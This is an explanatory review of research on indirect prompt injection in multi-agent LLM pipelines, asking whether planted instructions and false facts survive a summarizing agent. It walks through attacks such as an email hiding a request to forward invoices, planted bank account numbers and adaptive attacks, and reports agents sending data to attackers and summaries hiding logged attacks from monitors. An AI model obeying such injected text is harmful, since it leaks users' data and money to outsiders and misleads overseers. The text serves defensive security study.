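# Whether Injected Instructions Survive Summarization in Quarantined Multi-Agent Pipelines

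## What is a quarantined pipeline, and what can cross its boundary?

A large language model is a program that continues a passage with the words likely to come next. Developers turn a model into an agent by connecting it to tools, so that some of its output triggers an action such as a search, a file edit or an outgoing email. Many systems now combine several agents. In a quarantined pipeline, one agent reads untrusted content, and another, which can act on the user's accounts, receives only what the reading agent passes on. Untrusted content is text an outsider could have written, such as a web page, an email or a file. The separation is meant to contain indirect prompt injection, in which an outsider plants an instruction in untrusted content so that a model reading it will act on it.

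Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" in *Not what you've signed up for*. Earlier work had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing into the model. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could instead leave text where an application would later retrieve it, and showed this working against Bing's GPT-4 chat, which picked up instructions that were invisible to the user on an open web page. They also listed email as a delivery route, since an assistant that processes incoming mail will process whatever a stranger sends. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, has since reported that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant.

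### Why the model cannot be left to sort it out

In SQL injection, a similar problem for databases, an attacker types a database command into a form field and the database runs it. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which tell the database in advance which part is the command and which is only data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that such a fix can't be applied to language models. The developer's instruction and a job applicant's CV arrive in one prompt, and the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all of it.

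The mixing begins at the first step of the computation, when a model converts each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) points out that a standard model uses the same embedding whether the token belongs to an instruction or to data, so the model has to infer the difference from context. The researchers changed the architecture to rotate the embeddings of data tokens. They then tested whether models carried out a stray instruction when it appeared in the instruction part of the prompt and ignored it when it appeared in the data part. Scores were 12 to 44 percentage points higher than for standard models. On one set of indirect injections, the average attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9%, but on a harder set it fell only from 45% to 36%.

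Developers also use role tags to label text as, for example, the user's message or a tool's output. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether these tags register inside the model. They trained classifiers on the model's internal states, using identical text under different tags so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tag. When they applied the classifiers to text whose style and tag disagreed, text that read like a user's message usually registered as one, even under a tool tag. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where role confusion, as measured by the classifiers, was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

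Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, put the difficulty formally. Take one internal representation, equally likely to come from trusted or untrusted text, and guess which. The best possible guesser has an error rate of

P = ½ (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if trusted and untrusted text produce identical distributions of representations and 1 if the distributions never overlap. Error reaches zero only when there is no overlap. For raw embeddings the overlap is obvious, because the word "the" has the same embedding everywhere. For the deeper layers, where the model settles what to do, Pant and colleagues assume it. Their theorem therefore rules out a guarantee, under that assumption, and is silent on how often a given model will fail.

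Attacks on the best models now rarely succeed. The Decoder reported that attacks on browser agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios, and that in a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for its predecessor. Despite these large improvements, a 2% success rate is still enough for an attacker who can email thousands of assistants for almost nothing. Pant and colleagues exclude from their theorem any system in which software outside the model decides which tool calls go ahead, and a quarantined design tries to use that exception.

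### Two models and a controller

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, the software developer Simon Willison (2023) started from the premise that nobody knew how to make a model immune to injected instructions. He asked what sort of assistant a developer could still responsibly build, and proposed one that uses two models. The privileged agent takes the user's request, makes the plan and calls the tools, and should never read untrusted content directly. The quarantined agent reads the untrusted content and has no tools that can cause harm, because Willison assumes it could "go rogue at any moment". A controller, which is ordinary software with no language model in it, sits between the two. It runs the tools, stores the results and determines what text each model receives.

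The whole design depends on never letting unfiltered text from the quarantined agent reach the privileged agent. Willison's reason is that a malicious prompt can probably make a model repeat the injection in its output, perhaps in altered form. Placing a summarizer in front of a powerful agent is therefore not enough to create a quarantine. He allowed an exception for output that software can verify, such as a choice from a fixed list of categories. Everything else should be passed as a reference, a name that stands for stored text.

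Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single coding mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged agent makes the rest of the effort useless.

### One email, three handoffs

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarize the latest email and reply to it. The email appears to come from a supplier and proposes moving a delivery to Thursday, 10 December. Further down, where the user may never look, it contains a request for the assistant to forward last month's invoices to an outside address. The quarantined agent reads the whole email in every design. The designs differ in the handoff, which is what passes from one agent to the next.

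**A free-text summary** gives the privileged agent a paragraph of prose. The paragraph may mention only the delivery. It may add that the email contains a request to forward invoices, which is accurate and arguably more useful to the user. Or it may list forwarding the invoices as a to-do item without saying who asked for it. The privileged agent can't compare the summary with the original email, and no simple software check can tell the harmless paragraph from the dangerous one. The task makes this harder, because a good summarizer ought to preserve requests so that the user can answer the email.

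**A typed or extracted value** has a form that the developer fixes in advance. The quarantined agent fills in whether the sender wants a new delivery date, and which date. Ordinary code checks that the date is a date, and the privileged agent then sees "yes" and "10 December". No field can hold the invoice request. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparable case, in which a separate model looks at each file and returns only whether it contains an invoice. A malicious file can trick that model into a false "yes", but the attacker could have got the same result by supplying a real invoice. This protection depends on keeping the fields narrow. If the developer adds a free-text field for the supplier's reasons, prose can cross again.

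When a **reference** crosses the boundary, the privileged agent receives a name but no content. In Willison's scheme, the privileged agent requests the latest email, and the controller fetches it and stores it as, say, VAR1. The privileged agent then requests a summary of VAR1. The controller passes the text to the quarantined agent, stores the summary as VAR2, and tells the privileged agent only that the summary is ready. The privileged agent then has the controller display VAR2 to the user. To answer the email, the quarantined agent drafts a reply, the controller stores it as VAR3, and the privileged agent calls the email tool with VAR3 as the body. The supplier's words never enter the privileged agent's context at any of these steps.

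Because the privileged agent sees only the reference, it cannot work out whether Thursday suits the user unless a checked value, such as the date, comes with it. The planted request may also remain in VAR2, which the user sees on screen. Willison warned that such text could be written to persuade the user to copy out private data by hand.

### Read, surviving, laundered, acted on

Suppose we test this assistant and find that the invoices stayed where they were. The attack could have stopped at any of several points, so it helps to have a separate word for each.

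The instruction is *read* when it enters the quarantined agent's context. It *survives* if it is still present in the handoff. It is *laundered* when the privileged agent treats it as coming from a trusted source, and *acted on* when the system sends the invoices. Most studies report the attack success rate, the share of attacked runs in which the system carries out the attacker's intended action. This measures only the last step.

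*Kill-Chain Canaries* (Wang, 2026) describes an experiment built around this complaint. Each planted instruction carried a unique string, and software logged whether the string reached a tool result, the summary that one agent wrote to shared memory, a second agent's reading of that memory, and an outgoing action. A final success rate of zero could mean either that the summarizer dropped the instruction or that it arrived intact and the second agent did not follow it. If a developer then replaces the second agent, the system is still safe in the first case but may not be in the second. In Wang's attacked runs, every model received every injection, so exposure alone could not show whether a model was safe.

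Wang's stages only roughly match the four outcomes. The log shows that the second agent read the marked text, but not whether it treated the text as trusted. The marker is a literal string, so a summary that paraphrased the request without the string would count as clean.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) uses "boundary laundering" for the case where a downstream agent takes untrusted data as trusted input. Laundering is distinct from survival because it depends on how the receiving agent treats the text. In the email example, the same paragraph of summary might reach the privileged agent as quoted material from a stranger or as part of its own instructions. The words survive equally well in both cases, but only the second is laundering. If the privileged agent receives only a reference to the text, a request can survive without being laundered, because the agent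 never reads it. Even when laundering occurs, the privileged agent may still refuse to send invoices to an unknown address.

Some injections can work without surviving as instructions. Greshake and colleagues described attacks that direct the summarizer to misreport the document. If the quarantined agent complies, the handoff contains a false statement instead of the instruction. The definition of survival therefore has to include planted values as well as planted commands.

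The user may not notice any of this. Wang's attacker wanted the legitimate task to succeed alongside the malicious one, and in compromised runs the agent could send the correct report to the intended recipient and then send another to the attacker. Similarly, the user here would get a summary and the supplier would get a reply, while the invoices went out in a separate message.

### Control flow, data flow and the attacker's reach

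Forwarding the invoices takes a tool call that the user never requested, so it is an attack on control flow, which is the set of tools an agent calls and their order. Data flow concerns the values that go into those calls. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) define a protection for each. Control-flow integrity means that the planner alone fixes which calls run, in what order and under what conditions. Data-flow security means that untrusted data cannot manipulate the arguments of those calls or the values that decide which branch of the plan runs. They write that a dual-LLM split guarantees control-flow integrity but does not prevent data-flow attacks.

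Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate the gap with an assistant that plans to read the user's calendar and then email the day's schedule to the user's boss. Text planted in a calendar entry can rewrite the entire body of the email, though it cannot add a step to the plan. In the supplier example, planted text could make the drafted reply agree to a higher price. If the plan takes the reply address from the body of the email, the attacker also chooses the recipient.

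An attacker can also exploit conditions in the plan. Suppose the privileged agent's plan accepts a new date if the supplier proposes one and otherwise asks for clarification. Whoever wrote the email then chooses which branch runs. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering and class it as a data-flow attack, since the untrusted data selects among paths that the planner wrote. Peters-Gill and colleagues' definition of control-flow integrity also permits branch steering, since it lets the plan depend on what tools return as long as nothing untrusted adds a path.

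Attacks on control flow and attacks on data flow call for different defences. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) rely on the separation between the two models to protect control flow. To protect data flow, they rely on labels that record where each value came from and stop it at sensitive tools. CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system, combines both defences. In April 2025, Willison added a note to his original post saying that CaMeL addressed flaws in his proposal.

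In the usual threat model, the attacker writes content but controls no model, code or user message. Wang's attacker fits that description, controlling a document, web page or database record but having no access to model weights, system prompts or the software running the agents. Studies differ more on what the attacker knows. Wang used undisguised instructions, while Foerster and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the user's task and the available tools and can roughly predict the plan. A low attack success rate in their tests is therefore stronger evidence of security than the same rate in Wang's.

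Quarantined pipelines also rely on the user's message being trustworthy, an assumption Willison flagged as weak. If a user copies text from an attacker's page and pastes it into a request, the text goes straight to the privileged agent and bypasses the quarantine.

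## How often do injected instructions survive a summary?

Wang's canary experiment gives the most direct count. In its two-agent relay, a token marked each planted instruction. The token reached the summary in 8 of 8 runs with GPT-4o-mini, 8 of 8 with DeepSeek, 3 of 20 with GPT-5-mini, and 0 of 40 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

These samples are small, but the ranges of plausible true rates are still far apart. By the Wilson method, a standard way to calculate error margins for a proportion, the true rate could be as low as 68% for the 8 of 8 result and as high as 9% for the 0 of 40 result. How much a free-text summary blocks therefore depends heavily on the model that writes it.

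### Where the injections stopped

The relay was part of a study of 950 runs on five models, in which every task was to summarize a document and email the result. Wang varied the model, the defence and the injection's route, such as a tool result, a PDF or the agent's stored memory. In the text runs without a defence, GPT-4o-mini carried out the attacker's action 53% of the time, and the Claude models did so in 0 of 164 runs. DeepSeek never did when the injection was in stored memory and always did when it came in a tool result, so testing only one of those routes would have given a misleading picture of its security.

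The PDF runs show why it helps to count surviving injections at every stage. In the runs below, the same model played both agents, and the injection was visible text in the document. Each row covers only three runs.

| Model | Token in the text the first agent read | Token in the summary | Token in what the second agent read | Token in the outgoing report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
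| GPT-4o-mini | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three of these models have a final success rate of zero, for different reasons. GPT-5-mini never called the tool that opens PDFs, so it never received the injection, and it also failed at the user's task. Claude Haiku read the injection and left it out of the summary. With GPT-4o-mini, the token survived the summary and reached the second agent, which didn't act on it.

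GPT-4o-mini's zero also depended on which model wrote the summary. When DeepSeek wrote it and GPT-4o-mini sent the report, the token went out in 3 of 3 runs. Wang suggests, but did not test, that DeepSeek copies the instruction word for word, while GPT-4o-mini paraphrases it too vaguely to trigger the action. If so, an instruction can partly survive a summary, with the token still present but the instruction no longer effective.

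Stage counts also help explain how the defences performed. One detector scanned the queries that an agent sent to its tools. In the PDF runs the injection arrived in the document, which the detector didn't scan, and the attack's success rate with DeepSeek stayed at 100%. When a filter checked writes to shared memory, no injection succeeded in six runs with DeepSeek or six with GPT-4o-mini, because the injection had to pass through one of those writes. But the filter failed on other routes, as did every other defence Wang tried, and the attacker didn't need to adapt to any of them.

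### Writing a summary and reading one

The count of 0 in 40 is for Claude models writing the summary. When Wang had GPT-4o-mini write the summary and Claude Haiku read it as the second agent, the token was sent out in 2 of 3 runs. When Haiku wrote the summary and GPT-4o-mini read it, the token never reached shared memory.

This may mean that Haiku drops instructions when it summarizes a document but follows them when they arrive in another agent's notes. That would be laundering, and developers couldn't infer how a privileged agent will handle a summary from how well it handles raw documents. But the margin of error on a result of 2 out of 3 ranges from 21% to 94%, and Wang calls the result a hypothesis for a larger study.

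*Bad Memory* (Gadgil and Sunku, 2026) found a similar asymmetry in newer systems. It tested the coding agents Claude Code and Codex on four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. It was difficult to get an agent to overwrite its memory files using untrusted content, but instructions already in those files could successfully attack current and later sessions. This makes Wang's reading more plausible but doesn't confirm it, because memory files are not summaries from another agent.

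Wang writes in the abstract of the study's latest version that routing memory writes through a verified model "eliminates propagation". The evidence is 0 of 40 in the relay and 0 of 9 in the PDF runs, all on one task. This is a good reason to prefer a resistant model as the summarizer, but much too little evidence to justify leaving the other agents unprotected.

### How far the canary counts generalize

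Wang's undisguised instructions are probably the easiest kind for a summarizer to recognize and drop, so Claude's zero may make it look more resistant than it is. Attacks that tried to get the agent to exceed its permissions worked in only 2 of 132 runs, which Wang attributes to weak payloads rather than to the models' resistance. Weak payloads could have lowered the other counts too.

All five models are now old, and several were small for their time. Wang tested no dedicated reasoning models such as o3. The experiment also doesn't show why the Claude models left the injections out. The cause could be their training, the system prompt or the design of the memory tool. If it is the prompt or the tool, a developer who uses the same model in a different pipeline may lose the protection. Wang reports 428 attacked runs without a defence, but the per-model counts add up to about 412, a difference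 too small to affect any of the main comparisons.

Wang checked by hand for runs in which a model quoted the token while refusing the instruction, and found none. Summaries that carry the attacker's influence without the token are harder to rule out. *Poisoning the Watchtower*, a 2026 study of models that summarize security logs, found that under naive defences, one type of injection never produced an explicit all-clear label in the summary. Yet in 96% of cases the summary omitted the attack recorded in the log, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act. Neither a monitor looking for the label nor Wang's token count would detect this kind of misreporting.

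*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on agent memory, uses a language model instead of a literal token to judge whether stored content derives from the injection. The model can recognize a paraphrase, but the count depends on its judgments being right. The benchmark also separates persistence, where the planted text stays in memory, from propagation, where the agent writes the content into new entries or rewrites harmless entries to include it.

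### A pipeline of six agents

Wang's relay has two agents and a single handoff. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) built a larger system for analysing financial documents, with an orchestrator that divides up the work and separate agents for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. They listed 14 ways to attack it and prepared 50 payloads for each, starting from examples by two security researchers and revising those that failed against the agents' system prompts. They ran every attack on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and reported the highest success rate of the three. An attack succeeded if the target agent did something outside its permitted scope.

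| Route of attack | System prompts only | With message signing | With boundary sanitizing | With all four defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User input | 19% | 19% | 8.4% | 3.8% |
| Tool outputs | 43% | 43% | 9.5% | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents | 31% | 2.8% | 31% | 1.2% |
| Manipulating the orchestrator | 28% | 18% | 22% | 3.4% |

The 31% figure for messages between agents is the most relevant to summaries, but it measures how often the receiving agent overstepped, not how often instructions survived. It averages four attacks, with rates between 26% and 36%. Some of these attacks begin with an agent that the attacker has already compromised, so they don't test whether an outsider's text could get that far. Because Paul and Nandy took the worst of three models each time, no single model may have averaged as high as 31%. Still, the figure shows that agents often acted on bad messages from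 other agents despite explicit guardrails in their system prompts.

Together, the four defences reduced the average success rate of the 14 attacks from 31.2% to 4.2%. (The category rates in the table imply a combined figure nearer 3.2%, but the reduction is about as large either way.) Message signing attaches a cryptographic signature and a record of the contributing agents to every message, and the receiving agent quarantines anything unsigned. Boundary sanitizing checks the format and length of each message and runs a classifier that looks for instructions. The third defence restricts each agent to the tools its role requires, and the fourth is a separate monitor that watches for unusual patterns of communication.

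Signing provided most of the protection for messages between agents, cutting attack success from 31% to 2.8% by itself. This is surprising because in one of the four attacks, a compromised agent puts instructions into its own output, and it would presumably sign that message like any other. A signature can prove which agent sent a summary, but it can't show whether an untrusted web page influenced the contents. Signing keeps out forged messages, but a summary altered by an injection still comes from the agent that signed it, so the 2.8% should not be read as the rate at which injections would pass through uncompromised summarizers that had been misled.

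The sanitizer inspects every message entering or leaving an agent. It cut attacks through tool outputs from 43% to 9.5%, but oddly, attacks through messages between agents stayed at exactly 31%. Paul and Nandy don't explain why it had no effect on those attacks.

Restricting the tools is easier to interpret. A retrieval agent without permission to run code can't run it, no matter what text it has read. In the tests, this stopped every attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role, and it would have done so whether or not the injection survived the handoff. But it did not change the 31%, because an agent can do damage with the tools and messages it is supposed to use.

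Paul and Nandy measured the 4.2% rate by testing a fixed set of payloads against the finished defences, and they acknowledge that an attacker who adapts could do better.

### Does summarizing dilute an injection?

The idea that an injection could spread from agent to agent predates these pipelines. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) tested injections that told each agent to pass them on. The first agent in the chain read an outside document, and later agents, such as a strategist, a summarizer, an editor and a writer, refined its output. The models were GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

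Injections spread further when every agent could see the full message history, because an injection could still reach later agents after one agent failed to repeat it. When agents saw only part of the history, one such failure stopped the spread, and the success rate was about 20% lower. In that setting, injections without the self-copying part often failed to get past the second agent.

GPT-3.5 resisted these attacks better than GPT-4o overall, but not because it was better at spotting them. When attacks on GPT-4o failed, it was mostly because the model ignored the injection. GPT-3.5 more often did nothing, made an error or garbled the injection when copying it. A summarizer can therefore block an injection because it isn't capable enough to follow it, and that protection disappears as models improve. Both models are long out of date, so the attack success rates against them are weak evidence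 about current models.

Lee and Tiwari also tried labelling each message with the name of the agent that wrote it. On its own, this reduced attack success by only 5%. The label was just more text in the receiving model's prompt, and nothing outside the model enforced it. Labelling worked far better when combined with other prompt-based defences, and one combination stopped all the attacks in the test.

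Mahoney, Erichson and Wei have since reported in an undated project update that summarizing agents often dilute or neutralize injections. However, injections optimized to persist survived summarization in their initial experiments. The update gives no rates.

The two halves of that report are consistent because they concern different attackers. A summary has to leave things out, and an instruction unrelated to the user's task is a natural candidate even when the model hasn't recognized an attack, so many ordinary injections will disappear. But this gives no assurance against an attacker who designs an injection to survive summarization. Lee and Tiwari's results fit this pattern. When agents saw only part of the history, ordinary injections died out early, while the ones designed to spread kept spreading. Wang's results complicate it, because undisguised directives passed through GPT-4o-mini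 and DeepSeek every time. Some summarizers seem to dilute injections on some tasks, but it would be a mistake to count on summaries to do this in general.

*Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026) studied agents that behave less safely after retrieving ordinary web pages with no planted instructions. Across six open-weight models, the average rate of unsafe behaviour was 22% without retrieval and 47% with it. Replacing each page with a factual 400-word summary lowered the rate to 39%, so about two thirds of the effect remained. The researchers attribute this to a good summary keeping the page's topic and stance, which were what affected the model. Planted commands may behave differently, but the result shows that shortening a text doesn't necessarily remove its influence.

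### Why a measured zero is not a guarantee

Some tests record no successful attacks because the task gives the agent little reason to take the action the injection calls for. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, Leong (2026) planted a forwarding instruction in a collection of company documents. In one session an agent had to find company rules and save them to memory, and in a later session the user asked it to draft an email. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 sent nothing to the attacker in 40 runs each, but they sent hardly any email at all because the user had asked only for a draft. When Leong supplied the content and asked the agent to send it, GPT-5.4 also sent data to the attacker in all 20 runs, GPT-5.6-sol in 5 of 20 and Haiku in 6 of 20.

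Haiku 4.5 is one of the two models that let no injected instructions into the summary in Wang's relay. A zero in one pipeline may not carry over to another, because the user's request partly determines what the model treats as worth passing on. Leong's agent was told to save rules, which gave it a reason to keep an instruction that a summary would drop. In an earlier round of tests, Leong got a zero because the agents could not retrieve the malicious document.

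Chance can also produce a zero. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. All the models gave way at least sometimes. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The contest tested single agents, with no summarizer in front of them, and an attack had to stay hidden from the user as well as work. Contestants could also see the conversation they were attacking, which real attackers usually can't, so the rates are not directly comparable with Wang's. But they give a sense of scale. If the true success rate in Wang's Claude runs had been 0.5%, the chance of seeing no successes in 164 independent runs would have been

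0.995¹⁶⁴ ≈ 0.44.

At a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, the chance of seeing no successful injections in the test would have been close to even. An attacker who could make 200 independent attempts at that rate would still succeed at least once about 63% of the time.

A larger sample would narrow that uncertainty, but only for the same kind of attack. Each injection *x* has some probability *p*(*x*) of getting through, and a test with a fixed set of injections estimates the average of *p*(*x*) over that set. An attacker looks for an *x* that makes *p*(*x*) large, and one can exist outside the set even if the average over the set is zero.

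In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get around a model's rules). Earlier evaluations had found attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The researchers used adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows about the defence and keeps revising the attack in response to the results. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

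Some of the reversals came on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tool-using tasks with planted injections that many defence papers use. Two defences that rely on prompting had attack success rates as low as 1% against the benchmark's standard attacks, but both rates rose above 95% under adaptive attack. The rate for a model trained to resist injections rose from 2% to 96%. Of four detectors that screen text for injections, the most resistant let 71% of the attacks succeed. On a selected subset of the tests, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while a group of human contestants together found a successful attack for every case.

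Nasr and colleagues conclude that an evaluation can't prove a defence robust, and can at best show that a serious attempt failed to break it. By that standard Wang's 0 of 40 is weak evidence, because nobody in that experiment was trying to get past Claude in particular. The 12 defences didn't include summarizers, so the 90% figure doesn't transfer to them. But a summarizer used as a security barrier is much like the detectors that failed. Both are models that read the attacker's text and decide what to let through, and an attacker who can observe the results can keep trying.

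## Do summarizers treat planted commands and planted facts differently?

Most injections described so far were commands. An attacker can instead plant a false fact, such as a new bank account number in an email that looks like a supplier's routine notice. The email contains no unusual instructions, but if the user later asks the assistant to pay the supplier, the money may go to the attacker.

In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of injection on summarizers. They studied compaction, in which a model replaces an agent's long conversation history with a summary so the agent can keep working. A compaction summarizer reads the whole session, including the user's own messages, so it isn't a quarantined agent. But like one, it reads untrusted text and writes prose that another component relies on. Here that component was Progent,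 which uses a model to turn the user's request into a policy listing the tool calls the agent may make. After compaction, the summary sits where Progent looks for the request, so the researchers could check whether an attacker's planted account number ended up in the policy.

The study separated two properties of a summary, retention and marking. Retention is whether the summary keeps the attacker's identifier, such as an account number or an email address. Marking is whether a summary that keeps the identifier also lets the reader tell who wrote that identifier.

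### Retention

Developers want a compaction summary to preserve exact names and amounts, because the agent needs them to resume work. Requesting those details also preserves the attacker's. Claude Code's eight built-in compaction prompts all call for detail. When GPT-4o-mini summarized banking tasks with them, retention ranged from 10% to 85% depending on the prompt.

More capable summarizers kept more of the planted content. When the account number came in a command, GPT-4o-mini kept it in 26 of 40 banking summaries, GPT-5.4 mini in 39, and GPT-5.5 in all 40. Longer sessions did not reliably reduce retention. When the researchers added up to 64 unrelated tool calls to a session, retention under Claude Code's default prompt held roughly steady or rose.

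If the summary drops the identifier, a policy can name it only by a lucky guess. Fei and colleagues prove that the probability of this is at most

ℓ² · 2⁻ʰ,

where ℓ is the length of the policy in characters and *h* is the identifier's min-entropy, which means that no single guess is right with probability above 2⁻ʰ. The reason is that a policy of ℓ characters contains at most ℓ² different strings, and each one is a single guess. For a random 16-digit account number and a policy of 2,000 characters, the limit is 4,000,000 × 10⁻¹⁶, or less than one in two billion. The experiments agree with this. Of 1,472 summaries, 918 dropped the identifier, and none of the resulting policies named it.

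But a summary that loses the account number can still be unsafe. It may still describe an unfinished payment, and Progent may then permit a payment without restricting who receives it. Of 410 banking policies, 78 allowed the attacker's transfer even though the summary had dropped the account number. When the researchers reran agents under policies like these, the agent reread the planted item, found the account number and completed the attacker's action in 26 of 80 runs.

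### Marking

Fei and colleagues counted a summary as marked if it contained any of a short list of words and phrases, such as "malicious", "suspicious" or "not from the user". When the identifier came in a command, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5 marked 219 of the 220 summaries that kept it. The researchers then replaced the commands with three kinds of ordinary data. The table gives the results for banking tasks and includes only summaries that kept the account.

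| How the attacker's account appeared | Marked by GPT-4o-mini | Marked by GPT-5.4 mini | Marked by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a command | 0 of 26 | 39 of 39 | 40 of 40 |
| In business prose | 0 of 3 | 1 of 11 | 5 of 16 |
| As a bare account field | 0 of 2 | 0 of 11 | 2 of 16 |
| In a notice the user wants acted on | 0 of 9 | 0 of 16 | 3 of 16 |

The two newer models marked every command in these tasks, but when the account was planted as data, they marked it in only 11 of 86 summaries. In a further test, the user first asked what a document contained and then, after compaction, asked the agent to act on it. Neither model marked the planted data in any of the 80 summaries. In live Claude Code sessions, the summaries marked the account in 16 of 17 cases when it came in a command. When it was a bare entry in a landlord's notice, every summary that kept it presented it simply as the landlord's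 account.

This difference makes sense because genuine bank notices almost never contain instructions addressed to an AI, so a command stands out. A forged change of account looks much like a real one, and a summarizer that flagged every account number would be useless, so the missing warning is not obviously a mistake. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about office documents. A false claim that a vendor holds a security certificate is ordinary text to the model, so it can enter a summary as though it were a genuine part of the document.

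The word list is a crude measure. It counts a summary that reads "the notice gives this account number" as unmarked, even though that wording identifies where the number came from, so the low rates for data exaggerate how often the summaries hid the source. The high rates for commands may also overstate how often a summarizer in a quarantined pipeline would mark them. In some of these sessions, the history showed Progent blocking the attacker's transfer or the agent declining it. That is a strong hint that something was wrong, and a quarantined agent that sees only the email would not have it.

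An unmarked fact did not always reach the policy. With the two newer summarizers, the policy's output included the attacker's account in only 5 of 54 cases when the account appeared in business prose or a bare field, but in 18 of 32 when it appeared in a notice the user had asked the agent to act on, which made the account number useful for the task. When the user asked about a document and later asked the agent to act on it, the output included the planted identifier in 55 of 80 cases if it was planted as data and 9 of 79 if it was planted in a command. Planted facts seem most dangerous when the user's request gives the agent a reason to use them.

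The gap extends beyond summarizers. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, found that against several agent defences, planted commands succeeded at most 0.7% of the time and planted data up to 50% of the time.

### How much does a warning help?

Under products' default compaction prompts, policies named the attacker's identifier after 7 of 230 summaries marked with a warning (3%) and 349 of 536 unmarked ones (65%). The warning itself may not have caused the difference, because a summarizer that recognizes an attack probably also describes the rest of the session differently.

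Fei and colleagues inserted one sentence into each of 150 summaries, flagging the identifier as a possible injection, and made no other changes. The share of policies that named the identifier fell from 61% to 39%, and no policy that had omitted it before named it afterward. So the warning has a causal effect, but a much smaller one than the gap between the 3% and 65% figures. One likely reason is that the inserted sentence sat beside text that still presented the payment as something to be done.

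How a summary presents a value matters even without a warning. Summaries written with the prompt from Gemini CLI, a coding agent, tended to record the attacker's payment as a transfer that Progent had blocked, and the policy named the account in 3 of the 20 banking summaries that kept it. With the prompt from OpenHands, another coding agent, summaries listed the payment as pending work, and the policy named the account in 9 of 11. Across the shipped prompts, when a summary described the payment as declined but contained none of the warning words, policies still named the account in 42% of cases.

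Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, provide independent evidence from a different kind of summary, the notes an agent stores for later sessions. They wrote pairs of conversation histories containing the same claim. The user stated the claim in one history, while in the other it came from a source the user had never endorsed, such as a third-party report. They checked whether the stored note gave the claim more authority than its source justified, for example by turning someone else's report into a fact about the user. This happened in 48 of 49 combinations of model and note-writing method. In the remaining combination, the model never stored the unendorsed claim.

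On average, the models dropped 74% of unendorsed claims, which hid how poorly they tracked sources. When Zhan and colleagues told the models to keep the claim, retention rose from 25% to 84%, and the note inflated the claim's authority in 56% of all cases, up from 22%. When they also asked the models to preserve the speaker and any endorsement, inflation fell to 10% of all cases, while retention barely changed. A low rate of misuse can therefore mean that a summarizer tracks sources well or merely that it omits many claims, which doesn't help someone who needs the information.

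Zhan and colleagues also gave finished notes to agents and measured how often the agents took an action that the source did not authorize.

| What the agent received | Unauthorized actions | Authorized actions completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claim with no source | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| Claim with its source named in prose | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| Claim with a general warning that memory may be unreliable | 26.2% | 26.1% |
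| Claim with a separate authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |

The general warning halved both unauthorized and legitimate actions, so it made the agents more cautious but no better at telling the two apart. Naming the source helped a little. The agents did far better when they received the source's authority as a separate label, although the test was designed so that these labels were always correct.

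Software can also preserve some of this information during summarization. In *Compaction Laundering*, Dabirsiaghi (2026) found that when coding agents recorded whether each message came from the user or a tool, planted text often survived in the summary, but the summary presented it as the contents of a document rather than the user's words.

### A limit on judging from text alone

Fei and colleagues prove a limit on what better summarizers and clearer warnings can achieve. It applies to every text-only system, meaning one that has only the text itself to show who wrote each part of its input. A summarizer followed by a policy generator is such a system.

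Suppose a landlord's notice gives an account number for the rent. Let *p*_L be the probability that the system allows a payment to that account when the real landlord wrote the notice, and *p*_A the probability when an attacker wrote it. Then

*p*_L − *p*_A ≤ TV(*P*_L, *P*_A),

where *P*_L and *P*_A are the probability distributions of everything the system reads in the two cases. TV is the total variation distance, the measure of overlap that Pant and colleagues used for a model's internal representations. Price, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, give the standard definition, which for text is

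TV(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ |*P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*)|,

with the sum running over every possible text *x*. The same number is the largest gap between the probabilities that *P* and *Q* give to any one set of texts.

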